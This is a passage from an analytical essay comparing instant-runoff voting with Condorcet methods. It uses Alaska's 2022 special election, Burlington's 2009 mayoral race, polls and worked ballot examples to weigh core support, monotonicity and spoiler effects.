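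Vanderklipp concludes that Peltola would still have won if the voters who marked only Begich had split between her and Palin in the same way as the Begich voters who marked a second choice. Of those who marked one, 64 percent chose Palin, but she needed at least 73 percent of the Begich-only voters to overtake Peltola. With a 64 percent split, Peltola would have led by about 2,160 votes. Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola was safer on the same assumption. Peltola needed about 70 percent of the Palin-only voters to overtake him, and only 10 percent of the Palin voters who marked a second choice preferred her. Begich would have beaten Palin even if every Peltola-only voter had ranked Palin second.

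The assumption may be wrong, though. Voters who rank only one candidate may differ from those who rank two, and Vanderklipp describes a bitter campaign between Palin and Begich, which probably put some of their supporters off ranking the other. Vanderklipp also argues that ranking nobody second is a legitimate choice. If so, leaving these voters out of the head-to-head comparison follows their wishes, but that argument doesn't apply to the 37,701 Palin voters who did state a preference between Begich and Peltola.

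After the election, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas complained that 60 percent of voters had picked a Republican first and yet a Democrat had won. His figure is correct, since Palin and Begich together had 112,783 first preferences, or 59.8 percent. But a majority of first preferences for a party's candidates is not necessarily a majority for whichever of them reaches the final round. Only 61,102 voters, or 32.4 percent, ranked both Republicans above Peltola by name, and 15,467 Begich voters preferred Peltola to Palin.

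### Burlington, March 2009

The mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, had five named candidates. RCVis' *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election* lists 2,951 first preferences for the Republican Kurt Wright, 2,585 for the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, 2,063 for the Democrat Andy Montroll, 1,306 for the independent Dan Smith, 35 for the Green candidate James Simpson and 36 for write-ins.

After Smith, Simpson and the write-ins were eliminated, Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Another 147 ballots ranked none of the three. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss then beat Wright 4,313 to 4,061.

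IRV therefore ranks Kiss first, Wright second and Montroll third, with the others below. Smith is minor relative to Montroll, so a voter who ranked Smith first and Kiss next counts toward Kiss's core support against Montroll. For this reason, the core totals come from the three-way round, not from the original first preferences. Montroll's total of 2,554 includes 491 votes transferred from eliminated candidates.

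Bristow-Johnson gives the ballots for the last three candidates, with the others removed.

| Highest of the three | Montroll next | Kiss next | Wright next | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,294 |
| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 | 2,981 |
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

On core support, Kiss beats Montroll by 2,981 to 2,554. When Wright's voters are included, 1,510 of them prefer Montroll and 495 prefer Kiss, so Montroll wins by 4,064 to 3,476. Wright also beats Montroll on core support, by 3,294 to 2,554, but loses by 3,664 to 4,597 when Kiss's voters are included. Montroll, like Begich, is the Condorcet winner despite losing both contests on core support. *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems* (Slatky 2010), a defense of IRV, gives 4,067 to 3,477 for Montroll against Kiss and 4,597 to 3,668 for Montroll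 against Wright. The figures used here are calculated from the table and differ from Slatky's by at most four votes.

The majorities resemble those in Alaska. Kiss won 51.5 percent of the votes in the final round, which was 48.1 percent of the 8,976 ballots in the first round. Of the voters who ranked Montroll and Kiss one above the other, 53.9 percent preferred Montroll, but they were 45.3 percent of all ballots. Only Montroll's majority over Wright was an absolute majority, at 51.2 percent of all ballots.

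The two elections differ in whether the IRV winner led on first preferences. In Alaska, Peltola led from the start, so plurality voting would have elected the same candidate as IRV on those ballots. In Burlington, Wright led both the first round and the three-way round, where Kiss was 313 votes behind him. Kiss overtook Wright only because Montroll, in last place, was eliminated and his ballots transferred, adding 1,332 votes to Kiss and 767 to Wright.

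Hyman and colleagues write that Peltola has "the most core support" and that the same holds for the IRV winner in any three-candidate election where the methods disagree. This is true of Kiss in Burlington if the phrase means winning every core contest, but false if it means having the largest group of core supporters against the last-placed candidate. Wright had 3,294 such supporters against Montroll, and Kiss had 2,981. Core support is always relative to a particular lower-placed candidate, so the candidates can't all be ranked on a single total. A rule that elected the leader on first preferences would have chosen Wright, who lost head-to-head to both Kiss and Montroll.

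## The case for requiring core support

Begich and Montroll each beat both rivals in head-to-head counts of all ballots, yet IRV eliminated them. Many defenders of IRV see nothing wrong with that, because they think a winner needs a body of voters who want that candidate most, and that second choices from other voters can't make up for the lack of one. Hill (2022), in *Alaska Election Results Show Why Condorcet Is Obsolete*, complains that Condorcet advocates judge ranked-choice elections by the wrong standard. Edelman, in *The Myth of the Condorcet Winner*, rejects what he describes as a consensus among legal scholars that the Condorcet winner, when one exists, is the best choice. Slatky, who wrote about Burlington, and Dennis (2008), in *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet*, make more detailed arguments. Dennis later helped write the formal definition of core support.

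### Preferred, or only disliked less

Slatky argues that a majority can prefer one candidate to each of the others without liking that candidate at all, because they may just dislike the others more. A candidate who beats every rival head-to-head seems to deserve to win, just as a football team that wins every game is the best team. But a football game has only two sides, while voters choose from the whole field at once.

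Rankings can't show which of these is true. In the opening example, 35 voters rank Right first, 33 rank Left first and 32 rank Center first, and all the Left and Right supporters rank Center second. Suppose voters also rate the candidates from 0 to 10, giving 10 to their favorite and 0 to their last choice. Center's supporters give their second choice 5. If the supporters of Left and Right give Center 1, the average ratings are 4.4 for Left, 4.0 for Right and 3.9 for Center. If they give Center 9, Center's average is 9.3 and the other two don't change. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a Condorcet method elects Center and IRV elects Left each time.

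So Slatky is right that a Condorcet winner may be a candidate whom most voters barely tolerate, but that doesn't make first preferences a better guide to how strongly people feel. Haensch (2026), in *The Story Your Ballot Doesn’t Tell*, writes that Begich had broad support but lacked "intensity of first-choice preference". In fact he had too few first preferences, and her own model of an election shows that the number of first preferences is different from their intensity.

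Haensch uses a 2025 Pew Research Center survey to place voters on a scale from –2 for Democrats to 2 for Republicans. Three candidates sit at –1.8, 0.4 and 1.6, and each voter ranks them by distance. Plurality voting elects the left candidate, and IRV elects the right one. The Borda count elects the center candidate, who is also the Condorcet winner.

A voter at –1.8 in this model agrees completely with the left candidate and is 2.2 away from the center candidate. A voter at –0.8 is 1.0 from the left candidate and 1.2 from the center one, and so prefers the left candidate only slightly. Both rank the left candidate first, and IRV counts both as core supporters.

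First preferences also depend on who else is running. Begich had 53,810 with Palin in the race. If her name were removed from the same ballots, he would have 87,859, even though no voter's opinion of him had changed. In 2024, when Palin wasn't on the ballot and other leading Republicans had dropped out, he had 48 percent of first preferences, up from 28 percent in the special election, according to Vanderklipp. Some of that rise had other causes, since Begich was better known by then and had Donald Trump's endorsement in a strong year for Republicans.

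IRV itself often elects candidates who rely on lower preferences. Hannah Pingree won Maine's 2026 Democratic primary for governor after starting with 23 percent of first preferences. Rosenman reports in *A ranked-choice election in Maine* that she had 50,552 first preferences and 111,750 votes in the final round, so more than half of her final votes came from people who had ranked someone else first. He finds that she was also the Condorcet winner.

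IRV sets no fixed minimum of first preferences and only requires that a candidate never be last. This weakens the defense that Pingree at least had enough first preferences to stay in the count. With three candidates and complete ballots, an IRV winner can have barely more than a quarter of the first preferences. The winner and the eliminated candidate must together have more than half, or the third candidate would already have won, and the winner must have more than the eliminated candidate. Begich was eliminated with 28.5 percent, which could have been enough to win a different three-candidate race.

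### The little-known candidate

Dennis's best-known objection concerns a candidate voters know almost nothing about. A and B are prominent, dislike each other and run dirty campaigns. C enters the race, says little and avoids positions that might put anyone off. Supporters of A and B detest each other's candidate and have no reason to think badly of C, so they rank C second.

| First | Second | Third | Voters |
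|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | 49 |
| B | C | A | 48 |
| C | A | B | 2 |
| C | B | A | 1 |

IRV eliminates C, who has 3 of the 100 first preferences, and A then beats B by 51 to 49. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48 in pairwise contests.

The voters in this example sincerely prefer C to the candidate they dislike, so they are not burying anyone. Dennis argues that they might not prefer C if they knew more. C might hold fringe views or have a history of corruption, which a serious campaign against one opponent would expose. He says that under a Condorcet method, C needs only to avoid giving voters a reason to vote against C, while candidates under IRV have to take clear positions to get enough people to rank them first.

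The obvious reply is that voters can leave an unknown candidate off their ballots, and that very few need to do so to stop that candidate from winning. If three of B's 48 supporters had marked only B, A would beat C by 49 to 48 and win under both methods. Hyman and colleagues calculate that 64 percent of Palin's voters and 69 percent of Peltola's ranked a second candidate in Alaska's special election, so roughly a third of each group stopped after one name. If a third of A's and B's supporters did the same in this example, C would lose to A by 49 to 35 and to B by 48 to 36.

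That weakens the example but doesn't refute it. Voters who think A would be a disaster, like those in Dennis's story, have a reason to rank anyone else above A. It is hard to say how many of them would do so for a candidate they had never looked into.

Another difficulty is that the same 100 ballots could come from a very different election. C might be a respected figure whom nearly everyone thinks would do the job well, but most voters might put party loyalty first. On the 0 to 10 scale used above, C has the highest average rating if the supporters of A and B give C more than about 4.8. In the opening example, Center needed only about 1.8. The fewer first preferences a Condorcet winner has, the higher the other candidates' supporters must rate that candidate to produce the highest average. This favors requiring core support, though much more strongly for a candidate with 3 percent of first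 preferences than for one with 28 percent.

C might not stay silent for long, either. Under IRV, A and B can safely ignore a rival with 3 percent. Under a Condorcet method, the first head-to-head polls would show C ahead of both, giving each of them good reason to look into C's past. A candidate could still escape scrutiny by entering very late or running in a minor race that nobody polls. Dennis's worry therefore seems most serious for elections to obscure offices.

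### How Alaskans rated the candidates

Polls that collect ratings as well as rankings give some idea of how warmly voters regard a Condorcet winner who comes last in first preferences. Alaska Survey Research's *Alaska Political Opinion Survey* (2022) questioned 1,201 likely voters in early July, six weeks before the special election.

| Opinion of the candidate | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
|---|---|---|---|
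| Very positive | 13.1% | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| Somewhat positive | 30.0% | 17.9% | 22.9% |
| Somewhat negative | 22.9% | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Very negative | 18.6% | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| No opinion | 12.3% | 17.2% | 2.5% |
| Never heard of the candidate | 3.1% | 30.7% | 0.7% |

Begich partly fits Slatky's description. About as many people viewed him negatively as positively, and most of the positive opinions were mild. Yet more people viewed him positively than viewed either of his rivals positively, and his share of very positive ratings was almost the same as Palin's. IRV sent Palin to the final round instead of Begich, although 60 percent of these voters viewed her negatively.

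Peltola, the IRV winner, had the most very positive ratings and, among people with an opinion, by far the best balance of positive to negative ratings. Someone who thinks enthusiasm should count for more than breadth of support could reasonably prefer her to Begich on these figures.

The poll results don't support the claim that IRV forces a leading candidate to become well known and take clear positions. Nearly half of those polled had never heard of Peltola or had no opinion of her, yet she led with 40 percent of first preferences. While 459 respondents ranked her first, only 438 viewed her positively, so at least 21 ranked her first without viewing her positively. Her party label probably accounted for much of her first-choice support, since she was the only Democrat in the race.

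The same firm polled 1,403 adults in late September, after Peltola had won the seat. *New poll republicans still struggle with ranked choice*, from the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, reports that 54 percent now viewed her positively and 27 percent negatively, and that only 7.4 percent didn't know who she was. Begich's ratings had hardly changed, at 42 percent positive and 40.6 percent negative. In July he had led Peltola 57 to 43 when the pollster eliminated Palin, and he led her 52.5 to 47.5 on the August ballots. By September, Peltola led him 54.3 to 45.7.

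The little-known candidate in Alaska was Peltola, and people thought better of her as they learned more. One case can't show that Dennis's worry is groundless, and having just won helped her. But voters can be unaware of an obscure candidate's good qualities as well as the bad ones, so ranking such a candidate low may be as large a mistake as ranking one high.

### Whether the pairwise winner would win a real two-way race

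Dennis's example raises a more general doubt about the Condorcet winner, often described as the candidate who "would beat" each rival one-on-one, because the ballots come from a three-candidate race. With only two candidates, the campaigns would spend their money differently and attack different people, reporters would look harder at each candidate, and different voters would turn out. Without Palin in the race, Begich might have lost some voters who came only for her. Slatky adds that many Condorcet winners could never get a two-way race because they lack the support to keep other candidates out.

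All of this is true, and the Alaskan polls show how fast a head-to-head lead can disappear. But this objection to Condorcet methods also applies to IRV, because the final round of an IRV count is a pairwise contest taken from the ballots of a larger race. Neither Palin nor Begich ever faced Peltola alone. In a separate runoff some weeks later, Peltola and Palin would have campaigned again, and Begich's supporters could have reconsidered a choice many of them had left blank. If rankings from a three-way race are too unreliable to show that voters preferred Begich to Peltola, they are also too unreliable to show that voters preferred Peltola to Palin.

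Dennis could answer that the two finalists have at least come through a campaign as leading candidates, whereas someone like C has not. This is a fair argument against C but a weak one against Begich, because 97 percent of likely voters had heard of him in July and his quarrel with Palin was one of the main events of the campaign.

A supporter of Condorcet methods also doesn't have to forecast how another election would have gone. They can point out that, on the ballots cast in this one, more voters ranked Begich above Peltola than the reverse. That counts in Begich's favor if one thinks majorities of this kind should count at all. Giving up the forecast does weaken the argument's popular appeal, because much of that appeal comes from the idea that the Condorcet winner would beat every opponent one-on-one.

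Alaska came closer to a two-way race in November 2024. Besides Begich and Peltola, the ballot had only a candidate of the small Alaskan Independence Party and a Democrat from outside the state who was in prison in New York. Begich led 48 to 46 percent on first preferences and won after transfers, as Vanderklipp describes. That agrees with the pairwise result from August 2022 but can't confirm it, because voters' opinions could have changed in two years and the September 2022 poll had shown the opposite result.

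### Whether each side should have a chance to win

Slatky's most distinctive argument is about what happens over time. He imagines a liberal and a conservative with between 40 and 50 percent of the vote each, and a moderate with 10 to 15 percent. The moderate is the second choice of both sides, and so is the Condorcet winner unless one of the others has a majority. Slatky thinks most of these voters would rather their own candidate had some chance of winning than none. He says an electorate sometimes wants leaders who will move the center, such as Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan. He argues that a rule favoring either extremists or moderates is unreasonable.

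Slatky doesn't think IRV shuts moderates out. His example is Joe Lieberman, who lost Connecticut's 2006 Democratic primary for the US Senate, ran as an independent and won with close to half the vote. He thinks Lieberman would have won easily under IRV.

A liberal can still win under a Condorcet method, and a majority of first preferences guarantees it, so the argument goes too far in suggesting that victory is impossible. When candidates and voters are placed on a line, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favorite, and the median voter's position shifts when enough people change their minds. Roosevelt won more than half of the popular vote in all four of his presidential elections, and Reagan in both of his, which would also have been enough under a Condorcet method. Reagan is the less certain case because his 1980 majority was narrow and some of his voters might have ranked the independent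 John Anderson first.

When the candidates sit on a line and one is a moderate, Condorcet methods prevent either side from winning before it has persuaded a majority. Whether this leaves voters worse off depends on how much they like the moderate. Suppose Left's supporters value a victory for Left at 1, for Right at 0 and for Center at some number in between. They gain from a final between Left and Right only if Left's chance of winning it is higher than the value they put on Center. Likewise, Right's supporters gain only if Right's chance is higher than the value they put on Center. The two chances add up to 1, so both groups can gain only if the values they put on Center add up to less than 1.

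If each side has an even chance of winning the final and both value Center at 0.4, everyone on either side is better off with the final than with Center. At 0.6, everyone is better off with Center. Slatky's claim about the 80 to 90 percent of voters who lean to one side therefore holds only if, on average, those voters consider the moderate closer to their worst outcome than to their best. That may be true where the moderate stands for nothing in particular, but it is less likely where each side fears the other. In that case, both sides might choose the moderate if they could bargain.

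One argument for requiring core support is that it allows more variety in who governs over many elections. If the two sides are evenly matched, IRV might elect a progressive mayor in some years and a conservative one in others, and each could try policies that a moderate never would. If those policies work, voters may come to support them. A Condorcet method would tend to elect one moderate after another. Some people would welcome that and others would call it stagnation, and counting ballots can't settle their disagreement.

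### A mandate to govern

Slatky also doubts that people would accept a winner like Montroll. The incumbent, Bob Kiss, was fairly unpopular, and Montroll's Democratic Party still ran well in Burlington even though it hadn't won the mayoralty in three decades. Despite these advantages, Montroll had only 29 percent of the vote when three candidates remained, and Slatky concludes that he had failed to make his case to enough people. Slatky expects that electing Montroll would have caused a louder outcry than electing Kiss did, especially once voters saw that Democrats could dominate mayoral races without finishing in the top two.

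Similarly, Dennis thinks a Condorcet method has almost no chance politically of being adopted, "rightly or wrongly", because it can elect someone who would come last in an ordinary American election. IRV resembles the two-round elections that many Americans already know.

This prediction about public opinion is plausible, but IRV winners face the same trouble. Burlington's voters repealed IRV in 2010, the year after it elected Kiss, although anger at his administration makes that vote hard to read as a judgment on the counting rule. In Alaska, Palin and other Republicans attacked the method after Peltola's victory. Vanderklipp reports that within months of winning a seat under ranked-choice voting, Begich introduced an unsuccessful bill to ban it in federal elections.

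A separate argument is that a winner needs committed supporters in order to govern. A mayor who wants to raise taxes or close a school needs people who will turn up and defend the decision, and voters who ranked the mayor second without much enthusiasm may not do that. There is no direct evidence for this from any government today. Broad acceptance might help a winner govern instead, because a winner ranked second by both rivals' supporters faces fewer determined opponents.

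Even defenders of IRV don't always tie a mandate to first preferences. Vanderklipp says that Begich won in 2024 with "a majority and a mandate", but he reached that majority only with votes from people who had ranked other candidates first. If lower preferences can help give a mandate to a candidate with 48 percent of first preferences, it isn't clear why they should count for nothing when a candidate has 28 percent. Most people would probably agree that 3 percent of first preferences is too few for a mandate.

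Someone who takes that view could support a fixed threshold, such as a rule that removes every candidate with less than 10 percent of first preferences and then elects the Condorcet winner among the rest. Under this rule, Dennis's C would lose, while Begich and Montroll would both win. The rule isn't strictly a Condorcet method, because it would sometimes reject a Condorcet winner, and 10 percent is as arbitrary as 5 or 15. But it would require a winner to have some core support without doing what IRV does, which is to eliminate the last-place candidate however close that candidate is to the others.

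### Counting strength of preference directly

If the concern is how much voters like the candidates, a ballot could ask them directly. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published Rosenman's analysis on his blog in July 2026, asked beneath it why anyone should care who would win head-to-head, since intensity of preference might matter too. He also noted that the Condorcet winner depends on which of the many possible candidates made it through earlier stages. Gelman would rather add up each candidate's pluses and minuses, and he called the search for the Condorcet winner "a blind alley". He acknowledged that a party choosing a nominee has to think about head-to-head races, because the general election will be one.

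Gelman's objection also applies to IRV, which uses fewer of the same rankings. *Condorcet Voting*, by Equal Vote, an American group that campaigns for rating ballots, explains that a voter's second choice on a ranked ballot may be almost as good as the favorite or almost as bad as the worst. Two well-known methods collect some information about this difference. Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under score voting, voters rate every candidate on a scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

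These methods can distinguish a well-liked compromise from a barely tolerated one, which neither IRV nor a Condorcet method can do. Distinguishing them means that the candidate a majority prefers can lose, even when there are only two candidates. If 60 voters rate A at 10 and B at 8, and 40 rate A at 0 and B at 10, B wins under score voting by 880 to 600, although 60 percent prefer A. Supporters of score voting think this result is right, because A's voters lose little and B's gain a lot. Critics say that nobody can check whether one person's 8 means the same as another's, and that voters who learn to use only the ends of the scale will have more influence than those who rate honestly.

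Equal Vote also mentions a compromise called Smith//Score, in which voters rate the candidates. The method first uses pairwise contests to find the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it, then uses the ratings to choose among them. When there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the group's only member, so the ratings make no difference. In a case like Dennis's, this method would still elect C, however little A's and B's supporters liked C.

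Ratings might not have settled the argument over Alaska. If every positive opinion in the July poll had counted as an approval vote, Begich would have won with 43 percent to Palin's 37 and Peltola's 36. When opinions were scored from 0 to 4, with no opinion counting as 2, Peltola's average beat Begich's by 2.47 to 1.96 among people who had heard of them. If people who had never heard of a candidate had given that candidate 0, Begich would have led Peltola by 1.90 to 1.72.

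## The case for counting every voter in every pair

Bristow-Johnson thinks the strength of a voter's preference should not affect the count. If one person strongly prefers A to B and another slightly prefers B to A, their votes should cancel out, because both have the same right to vote. A ballot that ranks A above B therefore counts as one vote for A over B, wherever the two appear on it.

Bristow-Johnson's rule for majorities is that if more voters prefer A to B than B to A, B should not win. Everybody accepts this when A and B are the only candidates, and he sees no reason to drop it when a third enters. In Burlington, 4,064 voters ranked Montroll above Kiss and 3,476 ranked Kiss above Montroll. Because Kiss won, Bristow-Johnson concludes that each of the 3,476 votes counted for more than each of the 4,064.

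A defender of IRV can answer that it treats every ballot the same way, as one vote in each round for the highest remaining candidate. That is also a form of equality, though a less demanding one than Bristow-Johnson's, which is sometimes impossible to achieve. In a cycle, every candidate has a rival whom a majority prefers, so his rule as he words it would exclude them all. Burlington's election had no cycle, and the rule selects Montroll.

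### Condorcet and Madison

Condorcet argued in a 1785 essay that a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others should win. Foley, a professor of election law at Ohio State University, is one of the main American advocates of Condorcet methods. In *The Real Preference of Voters*, he argues that James Madison, a principal author of the US Constitution, came to share Condorcet's view late in life.

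His evidence is a letter that Madison wrote in August 1823 to George Hay, a Virginia lawyer. When no presidential candidate has a majority in the Electoral College, the House of Representatives chooses among the top three, with one vote for each state. Madison wanted the members of both chambers to choose between the top two instead, with one vote each. Madison also wondered whether three candidates would be better, because the one in third place often "would in a question with either of the two first, outvote him". That candidate would be "the real preference of the Voters", meaning the members of Congress. In Alaska, Begich also finished third but would have beaten either of the top two head-to-head.

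Madison dropped the idea at once. He feared that Congress would find it hard to decide quickly among three candidates when none of their parties had a majority. Foley takes this as a sign that Madison also understood cycles, but the letter doesn't show that, because three parties can deadlock even when there is a Condorcet winner, if each keeps voting for its own candidate. Madison doesn't mention Condorcet. He had received a copy of the 1785 essay in 1788, but it was a gift for the governor of Virginia, and Foley reports that other scholars doubt Madison had time to absorb it before sending it on. The letter is good evidence that an experienced politician saw the case for a third-placed candidate, but contains little argument for electing one.

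### Red, Purple and Blue

In a primer on Condorcet voting, Foley and Maskin (2025) base the case for counting every voter in every pair on three principles. Majority will means that a majority's choice should prevail. Compromise means that a middle course is better than either of two opposing extremes. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, means that the collective choice between two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two.

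They apply the principles to one set of ballots.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

IRV eliminates Purple, and Red then beats Blue by 70 to 30. Plurality voting and a separate runoff would elect Red as well. Yet 55 percent of voters prefer Purple to Red, and 70 percent prefer Purple to Blue.

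Foley and Maskin say that only Condorcet voting always satisfies majority will. This is true by definition, because they take majority will to mean electing the candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival. The core support criterion likewise only restates IRV.

Purple is also the compromise candidate, who beats Red with the help of Blue's supporters and beats Blue with the help of Red's. But when compromise conflicts with majority will, Condorcet methods follow the majority. If 51 percent of voters ranked the candidates Red-Purple-Blue and 49 percent ranked them Blue-Purple-Red, Red would be the Condorcet winner even though Purple would be nobody's last choice.

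The argument from independence is better because it starts from a result that both sides accept. Suppose Blue's supporters all change their ranking to Purple-Red-Blue. Every voter now puts Blue last, Purple has 55 percent of first preferences, and any reasonable method, including IRV, elects Purple. Changing those ballots back doesn't alter anyone's ranking of Purple and Red, so if Purple was a better choice than Red before, Purple still is. Blue shouldn't win either, with 30 percent of first preferences and no second choices, so Purple should win.

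To resist this, a defender of IRV has to deny that Blue is irrelevant. Foley and Maskin call Red and Purple the serious candidates, but Blue has more first preferences than Purple. Which of Blue and Purple is the also-ran depends on whether one looks at first preferences or pairwise contests, and that is the point in dispute. Still, the defender must accept the awkward result that the 30 percent who rank Blue first are the reason IRV elects Red instead of Purple, although all of them prefer Purple to Red.

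### Losing candidates who change the result

Most people know failures of independence as the spoiler effect. Bristow-Johnson defines a spoiler as a candidate who loses but whose presence changes who wins. He complains that campaigners promise IRV will eliminate spoilers when that is only partly true.

With three candidates, the promise holds for whoever comes last, because taking that candidate off the ballots leaves the final round unchanged. But removing the losing finalist can change the winner. Without Blue, Purple would beat Red. Without Wright, on the same ballots, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 588 votes, and without Palin, Begich would have beaten Peltola. Whenever a Condorcet winner loses a three-candidate IRV race, the losing finalist is a spoiler in this sense.

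Wright led until the last round, so "spoiler" is an odd word for him, but Bristow-Johnson is mainly concerned with the voters. In Burlington, 1,510 people preferred Wright to Montroll and Montroll to Kiss. When the city later considered bringing IRV back, former Vermont governor Howard Dean told voters that "you can still get your second-choice vote". These 1,510 voters didn't get theirs, because Montroll had been eliminated before Wright lost.

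Some of them would have done better by not voting. If 587 of these voters and 154 of those who chose only Wright had stayed home, Wright would have finished third, with 2,553 votes to Montroll's 2,554. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 3,477 to 3,476.

### When more support makes the winner lose

Hyman and colleagues defend IRV, but they give an example from Alaska of how it violates monotonicity, meaning that a winner can lose because some voters rank her higher. If 5,164 of Palin's voters had instead ranked Peltola, the winner, first, Palin would have had 53,809 first preferences, one fewer than Begich. IRV would then have eliminated Palin, and Peltola would have lost to Begich.

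Whether Peltola then loses depends on which of Palin's voters move, and Hyman and colleagues don't specify that. The ballot totals settle it.

| The 5,164 voters who move to Peltola | Begich | Peltola | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All had marked only Palin | 87,859 | 84,615 | Begich |
| All had ranked Begich second | 82,695 | 84,615 | Peltola |
| A cross-section of Palin's voters | about 84,880 | about 84,300 | Begich |

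When a voter who had marked only Palin moves to Peltola, Peltola gains a vote and Begich loses none. If that voter had ranked Begich second, Begich also loses the vote he would have received once Palin was out. If the movers come from these two groups, Begich wins as long as no more than 3,243 of them had ranked him second. The cross-section, in which each group of Palin's voters moves in proportion to its size, also makes Peltola lose, by roughly 580 votes. The example therefore depends on who moves, but it doesn't require an unusual group of voters.

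In the first and third cases, Peltola gains more than 5,000 first preferences from a rival, nobody else changes their ballot, and she loses her seat. A Condorcet winner can't lose this way under a Condorcet method, because ranking that candidate higher can only widen their leads.

### The reply from core support

Hyman and colleagues accept that IRV has both properties but deny that they are faults. In their view, Palin was far from irrelevant to the choice between Peltola and Begich. She was major relative to Begich, so the core contest between Peltola and Begich excluded her supporters. When 5,164 voters leave her, she becomes minor, and her remaining supporters join that contest. If the voters who left are all people who marked only Palin, her remaining supporters favor Begich by 34,049 to 3,652.

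Advocates of counting every voter in every pair argue that it must be possible for gaining votes to hurt a candidate, or for losing votes to help, under any rule that counts a minor candidate's supporters when comparing two other candidates but excludes a major candidate's supporters. Under such a rule, a candidate who gains enough votes to become major takes away their own supporters' influence over that comparison, and losing votes can restore it.

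The reply is correct for the core support criterion as they define it. Only IRV meets that criterion, and IRV violates both independence and monotonicity, so no method that meets the criterion can satisfy either requirement. Someone who wants core support in this strict sense has to accept results like the one in the Alaska example.

But a critic can instead treat the example as a reason to reject the criterion. The reply also doesn't address weaker requirements for core support, such as the compromise rule with a 10 percent threshold, which elects the Condorcet winner among the candidates who pass it. Ranking that winner higher can't bring back a removed candidate or turn any of the winner's pairwise victories into defeats, so the winner still wins. When such a winner exists, a voter who thinks winners need some first preferences therefore doesn't have to accept failures of monotonicity.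 The rule can still violate independence, because a candidate with 8 percent might pass the threshold if a similar candidate dropped out.

Under IRV, Palin's supporters help choose between Begich and Peltola if she has 53,809 first preferences but not if she has 58,973, and nothing in the criterion itself justifies the difference.

### What cycles do to the claim of independence

Condorcet methods can't fully satisfy independence either. Foley and Maskin give their own example of a cycle, in which 35 percent of voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 34 percent B-C-A and 31 percent C-A-B. A beats B by 66 to 34, B beats C by 69 to 31, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, chooses A.

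Without B on the ballots, C beats A by 65 to 35, so B was a spoiler. The same problem would have arisen if B or C had won. In any cycle of three, the winner beats one rival and loses to the other, so removing the beaten rival makes the other one win. Every method that follows the majority when two candidates are left has this problem.

Arrow proved a more general result for elections with three or more candidates. If a method turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, and ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, it can satisfy independence only if one voter is a dictator.

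In the March 2025 draft of their primer, Foley and Maskin wrote that Condorcet voting always satisfies independence. The version they published in July limits the claim to elections with a Condorcet winner. Even the narrower claim needs care, because a new candidate can create a cycle. In the example, C would beat A in a two-candidate race, but if B enters, the three form a cycle and minimax elects A.

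In a three-candidate race with a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet method never has a spoiler, while IRV sometimes does. If there is a cycle instead, both methods have a spoiler. Foley and Maskin consider cycles too rare to matter much. They note that Graham-Squire and McCune found only 2 cycles among 185 American IRV elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences.

### Total vote runoff

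Several proposals would keep the ranked ballot and change only the rule for eliminating candidates. *Total Vote Runoff* (Foley, 2023) describes one that Foley developed with Maskin. With three candidates, it is the same as the Borda elimination rule, and a candidate's "total votes" are the Borda score. Foley expects voters to find the new name easier.

Foley illustrates it with an imagined race for the US Senate in Ohio. J.D. Vance and Tim Ryan were the real candidates in 2022, and he adds the retiring Republican senator, Rob Portman.

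| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ryan | Portman | Vance |
| 35% | Vance | Portman | Ryan |
| 7% | Portman | Ryan | Vance |
| 18% | Portman | Vance | Ryan |

IRV eliminates Portman first and elects Vance over Ryan by 53 to 47. Total vote runoff adds up each candidate's votes across the pairwise contests, which gives Portman 125, Vance 88 and Ryan 87. It eliminates Ryan first, although he has the most first preferences, and Portman then beats Vance by 65 to 35. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average total, so total vote runoff never eliminates one.

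That guarantee depends on how officials count ballots that don't rank every candidate. Foley's rule splits the missing votes among the candidates the voter left unranked. In a three-candidate race, a ballot marked only for A gives A two votes and B and C half a vote each. Giving unranked candidates nothing instead can eliminate a Condorcet winner.

Suppose 30 voters mark only A, 30 mark only B, 3 rank the candidates A-C-B, 3 rank them B-C-A, 17 rank them C-A-B and 17 rank them C-B-A. C beats both rivals by 37 to 33. If a ballot that ranks neither candidate in a pair gives them nothing, C has 74 total votes across its two pairs and A and B have 83 each, so C is eliminated. If that ballot gives each of them half a vote, C has 104 and A and B have 98 each.

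When the pairwise results form a cycle, total vote runoff can violate monotonicity, as IRV can, so ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose. Suppose 33 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 30 rank them B-C-A, 34 C-A-B and 3 B-A-C. C has the fewest total votes, with 98 against 99 for B and 103 for A, and is eliminated. A then beats B by 67 to 33. If the three B-A-C voters move A to the top, B falls to 96 and is eliminated instead, and C beats A by 64 to 36.

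### Bottom-two runoff

Bristow-Johnson prefers a rule that he credits to Rob LeGrand. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest votes face each other in a pairwise contest that uses all the ballots. The loser leaves the race, and the ballots transfer as usual. A Condorcet winner can't lose any of these contests, so that candidate wins the election.

Montroll and Kiss were the bottom two in Burlington's three-way round. Under the rule, Montroll would have eliminated Kiss and then beaten Wright in the final. In Alaska, Begich would have eliminated Palin and then beaten Peltola. Bristow-Johnson's draft legal text for the rule differs little from an ordinary IRV law. He argues that IRV already uses every ballot to compare two candidates in the last round, and that officials should make the same comparison whenever they eliminate someone.

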